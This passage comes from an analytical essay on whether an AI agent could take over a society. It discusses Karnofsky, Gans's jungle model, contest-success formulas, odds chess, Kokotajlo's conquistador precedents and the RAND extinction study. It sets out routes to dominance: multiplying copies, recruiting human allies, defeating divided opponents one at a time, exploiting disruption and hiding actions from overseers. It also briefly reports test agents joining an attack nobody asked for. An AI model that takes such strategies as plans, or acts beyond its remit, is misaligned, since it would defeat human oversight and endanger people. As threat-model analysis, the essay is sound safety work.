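People use the analogy with the chess engine Stockfish to argue that a superintelligence is worth worrying about even if no one can explain exactly how it would win. But we expect Stockfish to win because it has beaten so many people, and no AI has a similar record of taking over countries. Stockfish also has advantages that an AI trying to take over a country might lack. It starts with as many pieces as its opponent, who can't add more or turn it off during the game.

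### Hundreds of millions of copies

An agent might not need to be smarter than people at all. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat", he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to work out how many copies its developer could run:

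1. Training the AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run the AI for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. The developer could use it to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

The copies would number over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers could grow quickly.

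The estimate is very rough, but even if each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run, the developer could still run three million of them, more than the number of people in the entire US armed forces.

The argument depends more on the copies' goals. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why to other essays. Most of the copies would also start out on companies' computers, doing work the companies had chosen. He accepts that people could try to switch off the servers, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself, for instance by recruiting human allies.

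The copies could do an enormous amount of work but would start with no territory and little property. Karnofsky expects them to turn that work into resources before people stop them. He may be right, but how long this would take depends on the suppliers, customers and officials who also slow down other ambitious projects.

### Capability on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, and they don't think better decisions would automatically turn into dominance. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that this is how it should be. For example, if a bank refuses to let an AI make payments above a certain size, the AI can make a larger one only by persuading someone at the bank or breaking in.

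They expect people and organisations to stay in charge. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their essay, controlling AI will be a growing part of people's work. Their expectation is partly a recommendation. If companies hand over control because it is cheaper, power will pass to AI systems without any of them seizing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer gains a decisive advantage from the sheer number of positions it can examine. They also count people's tools as part of human ability, so progress in AI can improve human performance too.

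Barak and Edelman make a similar point about companies that have AI advisers. If an agent's opponents also use AI, its advantage over them may be much smaller than its advantage over people alone. But AI helps these opponents only if it is on their side. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems that people turn to for help may be coordinating with the ones those people are fighting. Opponents may also be too slow in a contest that lasts minutes, such as a cyberattack, if they wait for a human to approve each decision.

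In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to descriptions of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) as a solvent that would dissolve human institutions. Many forecasts do fail to explain how this would happen. But an agent seeking dominance might want to keep institutions intact, because a ministry whose staff follow orders is more useful to whoever controls it than one that has collapsed.

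### Whether AI systems would hold each other back

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI, but not to his. He says that if AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with humanity's.

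Suppose an agent has 40 units of strength, a rival AI has 30 and the people opposing the agent have 30, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the contest. If the rival helps the people, the agent has a 40% chance of winning. If the rival stays out, the agent's chance is 40/70, or about 57%. If the rival joins the agent, their joint chance is 70%. The rival's choice affects the outcome about as much as a large change in the agent's own strength would.

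AI agents have so far both cooperated with and betrayed each other. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack that nobody had asked them to carry out. In the simulated vending competition, one model undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Copies of one model seem more likely to cooperate with each other than systems from competing companies, but this evidence is too limited to be sure.

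An AI might also hesitate to create a stronger AI. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from an economic model called the jungle, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. In this model, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up with all the resources if it is stronger than every human and can always use more.

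Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no power and has to acquire it. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in what it lacks. A specialist in gaining power would have a different goal from the paperclip AI, want everything it could get and soon be the stronger of the two. It would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's, so the paperclip AI never switches it on.

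The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. An AI that could improve itself directly, or give a specialist its own goal, would have no reason to hold back. A human who underestimated the danger might also switch on the power-seeking AI first.

The jungle model also has an unusual rule against forming coalitions. If three agents have strengths of 10, 9 and 8, the strongest takes everything, even though the other two have a combined strength of 17. In a real society, the two weaker agents could join forces, so a slight lead over every individual would be far from a decisive strategic advantage.

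### A simple model of a contest

How much better does an agent have to be if it starts with less? Economists often model such contests with a formula that turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. A simple version is:

chance of winning = ax / (ax + y)

- x is the agent's resources.
- y is its opponents' resources.
- a is the agent's advantage in using resources. If a is 10, the agent gets as much from £1 as its opponents get from £10.

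Nobody has measured a for an AI taking on a society, so this example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the agent has 1% of all resources, so x is 1 and y is 99. With no advantage, its chance of winning is 1%. With a tenfold advantage, its chance is 10/109, or about 9%. It needs a 99-fold advantage to have an even chance.

The answer changes a great deal if the agent can gain resources or allies:

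| Situation, with a tenfold advantage | Agent's strength | Opponents' strength | Agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has 1% of resources | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Opponents' own AI makes them five times as effective | 10 | 495 | 2% |
| Agent's resources double four times while opponents' stay the same | 160 | 99 | 62% |
| Holders of 20 units switch sides and use them no better than before | 30 | 79 | 28% |
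| Holders of 20 units switch sides and the agent gets its tenfold advantage from them too | 210 | 79 | 73% |

For an agent with 1% of the world's resources, growing faster than its opponents therefore matters more than using that 1% cleverly. If the opponents' resources also double four times, the agent's chance is still 9%. Allies help much more if they let the agent direct their resources.

The agent also benefits when its opponents don't unite. Suppose the 99 units belong to 11 groups of nine units each, and the agent takes them on one at a time, keeping the resources of each group it beats. Its chance against the first is 10/19, or 53%. If it wins, it has ten units and a strength of 100, so its chance against the second is 92%. Its chance of beating all 11 is about 40%, compared with 9% against all of them together.

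That gain comes entirely from the agent using captured resources better than their former owners did. If it used them only as well, its chance of beating all 11 groups would fall back to 9%. The calculation also assumes that the remaining nine groups don't join forces even after seeing the first two lose.

A further assumption is that a side with twice the strength is only twice as likely to win. In some contests, a small lead is nearly always enough. To allow for this, the model can raise both strengths to a power, m:

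chance of winning = (ax)^m / ((ax)^m + y^m)

If m is 3, differences in strength matter more, and an agent with a strength of 10 against 99 has only a 0.1% chance of winning. If m is 0.5, luck plays a larger part and the agent's chance is 24%. An agent that is already ahead, with a strength of 200 against 99, has a 67% chance in the original model, 89% when m is 3 and 59% when m is 0.5. The unpredictability of societies therefore helps a weak agent and makes a strong one less likely to win. The break-even point doesn't move, because equal strengths give an even chance whatever m is.

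Complete world domination would probably take more than one victory. An agent with a 60% chance of winning each of five independent contests has only about an 8% chance of winning them all. Its chances would be better if each win made the next one easier, as in the example of the 11 groups.

### Chess with missing pieces

Stockfish and its opponent start with equal forces, but a stronger chess player can give odds by starting without one of their pieces. Games at odds are a rough way to measure how far skill can make up for missing resources.

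Elo ratings estimate a chess player's strength. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500 and a strong human grandmaster's is about 2,500. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 points. The table combines these figures with the usual values of the pieces.

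| Piece AlphaZero gives up | Value in pawns | Effective rating | Expected score against a grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,500 | 99.7% |
| Knight | 3 | 2,900 | 91% |
| Rook | 5 | 2,500 | 50% |
| Queen | 9 | 1,700 | 1% |

In chess, each side starts with pieces worth 39 pawns, not counting the king. Losing a queen, which is less than a quarter of that total, would turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss.

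The Elo formula is another form of the contest model. Every 400 points multiplies a player's strength by ten, so AlphaZero's 1,000-point lead is roughly a 316-fold advantage. Giving up a rook cancels that lead, so in chess an enormous advantage in skill is worth only a modest advantage in material.

These figures are calculated, not taken from match results. The value of a pawn in rating points varies with the players and the time limit, and a program designed for odds games might do better by setting traps that people tend to miss. Nobody knows how many pawns a police force or a power station is equivalent to.

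Chess also leaves out ways an agent might make up for a shortage of resources. A player who is a queen down can't borrow a rook or hire the other side's knights. If an agent in a society can borrow resources or hire people, odds chess makes its position look worse than it is. But chess also doesn't let the weaker player ask for help or stop the game.

### Three conquests

A few small forces in history have overcome an enormous disadvantage. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early 16th century.

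Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and then had to fight his way out of the city. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Together they took Tenochtitlan, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them as well.

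Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo, who says he isn't a historian, thinks better technology only partly explains the invaders' success. He thinks they were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy because they had done similar things before. They knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves. He concludes that a small AI with a moderate advantage might take over the world in mildly favourable conditions. It could do this by advising one human faction, which would defeat the others and gradually come to depend on the AI.

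Historians give much more weight to disease and local politics. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues against the idea that a few brilliant Spaniards overwhelmed passive natives. The Publishers Weekly review describes his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, in which the Spaniards' allies vastly outnumbered them. According to the study guide SuperSummary, he lists five factors that together explain the outcome, beginning with epidemic disease. He agrees that weapons mattered, but not that they explain everything.

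Cortés's final army fits this account, since only about 1% of it was Spanish. He persuaded allies who held most of his side's resources to fight alongside him, so his victory doesn't imply a hundredfold advantage in the contest model. This makes the victory less impressive militarily but not much more reassuring, because his allies also ended up under Spanish rule.

Disease raises a harder problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. By some estimates, smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Population loss alone can't explain the Spanish victory, because an empire of millions would still vastly outnumber Pizarro's 168 soldiers after losing 90% of its people. But an epidemic that kills rulers, generals and farmers can reduce a state's ability to fight by much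 more than 90%.

Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped the limit after reading three long history books, but he doesn't explain in the essay what changed his mind. The narrower claim seems easier to defend in the cases of Mexico and Peru, although civil wars and other disruptions are common enough that an agent might only have to wait for one.

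Albuquerque's success doesn't depend on disease, but he had a smaller goal. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between about 1500 and 1800, and that they dominated the seas largely by default, because the major Asian and African states cared mostly about land. On land, small European expeditions depended on local allies and often deferred to local rulers, according to the New York Journal of Books review. StrategyPage's review adds that Europeans won large land empires only in the Americas and mostly held small coastal outposts elsewhere.

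So a small force could gain control of something valuable that stronger states weren't trying hard to defend. An AI agent might do the same with a neglected market or a poorly protected computer network. Albuquerque's capture of ports is much weaker evidence that an AI agent could take something a government is determined to keep.

The comparison with AI overstates the danger in some ways and understates it in others. The Aztecs and Incas had never encountered Europeans, while an AI's developers build it, test it and can often read what it writes. But people may trust an AI more than the Aztec emperor trusted Cortés, and an AI could copy itself, which the invaders couldn't do.

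### Extinction is harder than dominance

A study published by the research organisation RAND in 2025 examined whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change.

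They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
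- the ability to keep going without people to support it

An AI that lacked any one of the four requirements would fail. This is less reassuring if an AI that meets one is likely to meet the others. An AI with a hypothetical 10% chance of meeting each requirement would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all four if they were independent, but a 10% chance if meeting one guaranteed meeting the rest. Some of the requirements do seem related. An AI that is good at persuading people, for instance, would find it easier to gain control of physical systems.

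Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that people would lose control first, and that an AI that already ruled the world could cause extinction later, without hurrying. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as a single sudden attack, but it assumes that an AI could gain and keep that much control, which is the main point in dispute.

AI dominance and human extinction can each happen without the other. An agent could dominate the world and keep people alive because it needed their work, or because it didn't care about them either way. The RAND team also excluded catastrophes that would leave some people alive, however many died, so its finding that extinction would be very hard to cause isn't evidence that such a catastrophe would be equally hard to cause.

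### Serious harm needs much less control

The bus agent needs the council, the drivers and thousands of passengers to cooperate for two years. Someone who wants to stop the buses for a day may need only to break the system that assigns drivers to routes. Doing damage is a coarse goal, in the sense that many different outcomes achieve it. Far more of the ways a day could go would leave passengers stranded than would match a particular timetable.

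Many obstacles to controlling a society therefore give little protection against harm. An attacker doesn't need to forecast five years ahead, know what the shopkeeper would accept for her parking space, or convince residents that the result is legitimate. Access to systems and the quality of their defences matter much more. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face without controlling any institution.

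An agent can also cause harm without doing better than everyone who opposes it. In the contest model, one side wins and the other loses, but an agent that is certain to lose can still injure people first. A person can cause similar harm by instructing an AI that has no ambitions of its own.

Lasting control is harder, because opponents can repair damage and close the gap that let the attacker in. A city with spare equipment and paper copies of its rosters might have its buses running again the next morning. The attacker would then need to find another way in while people were expecting an attack.
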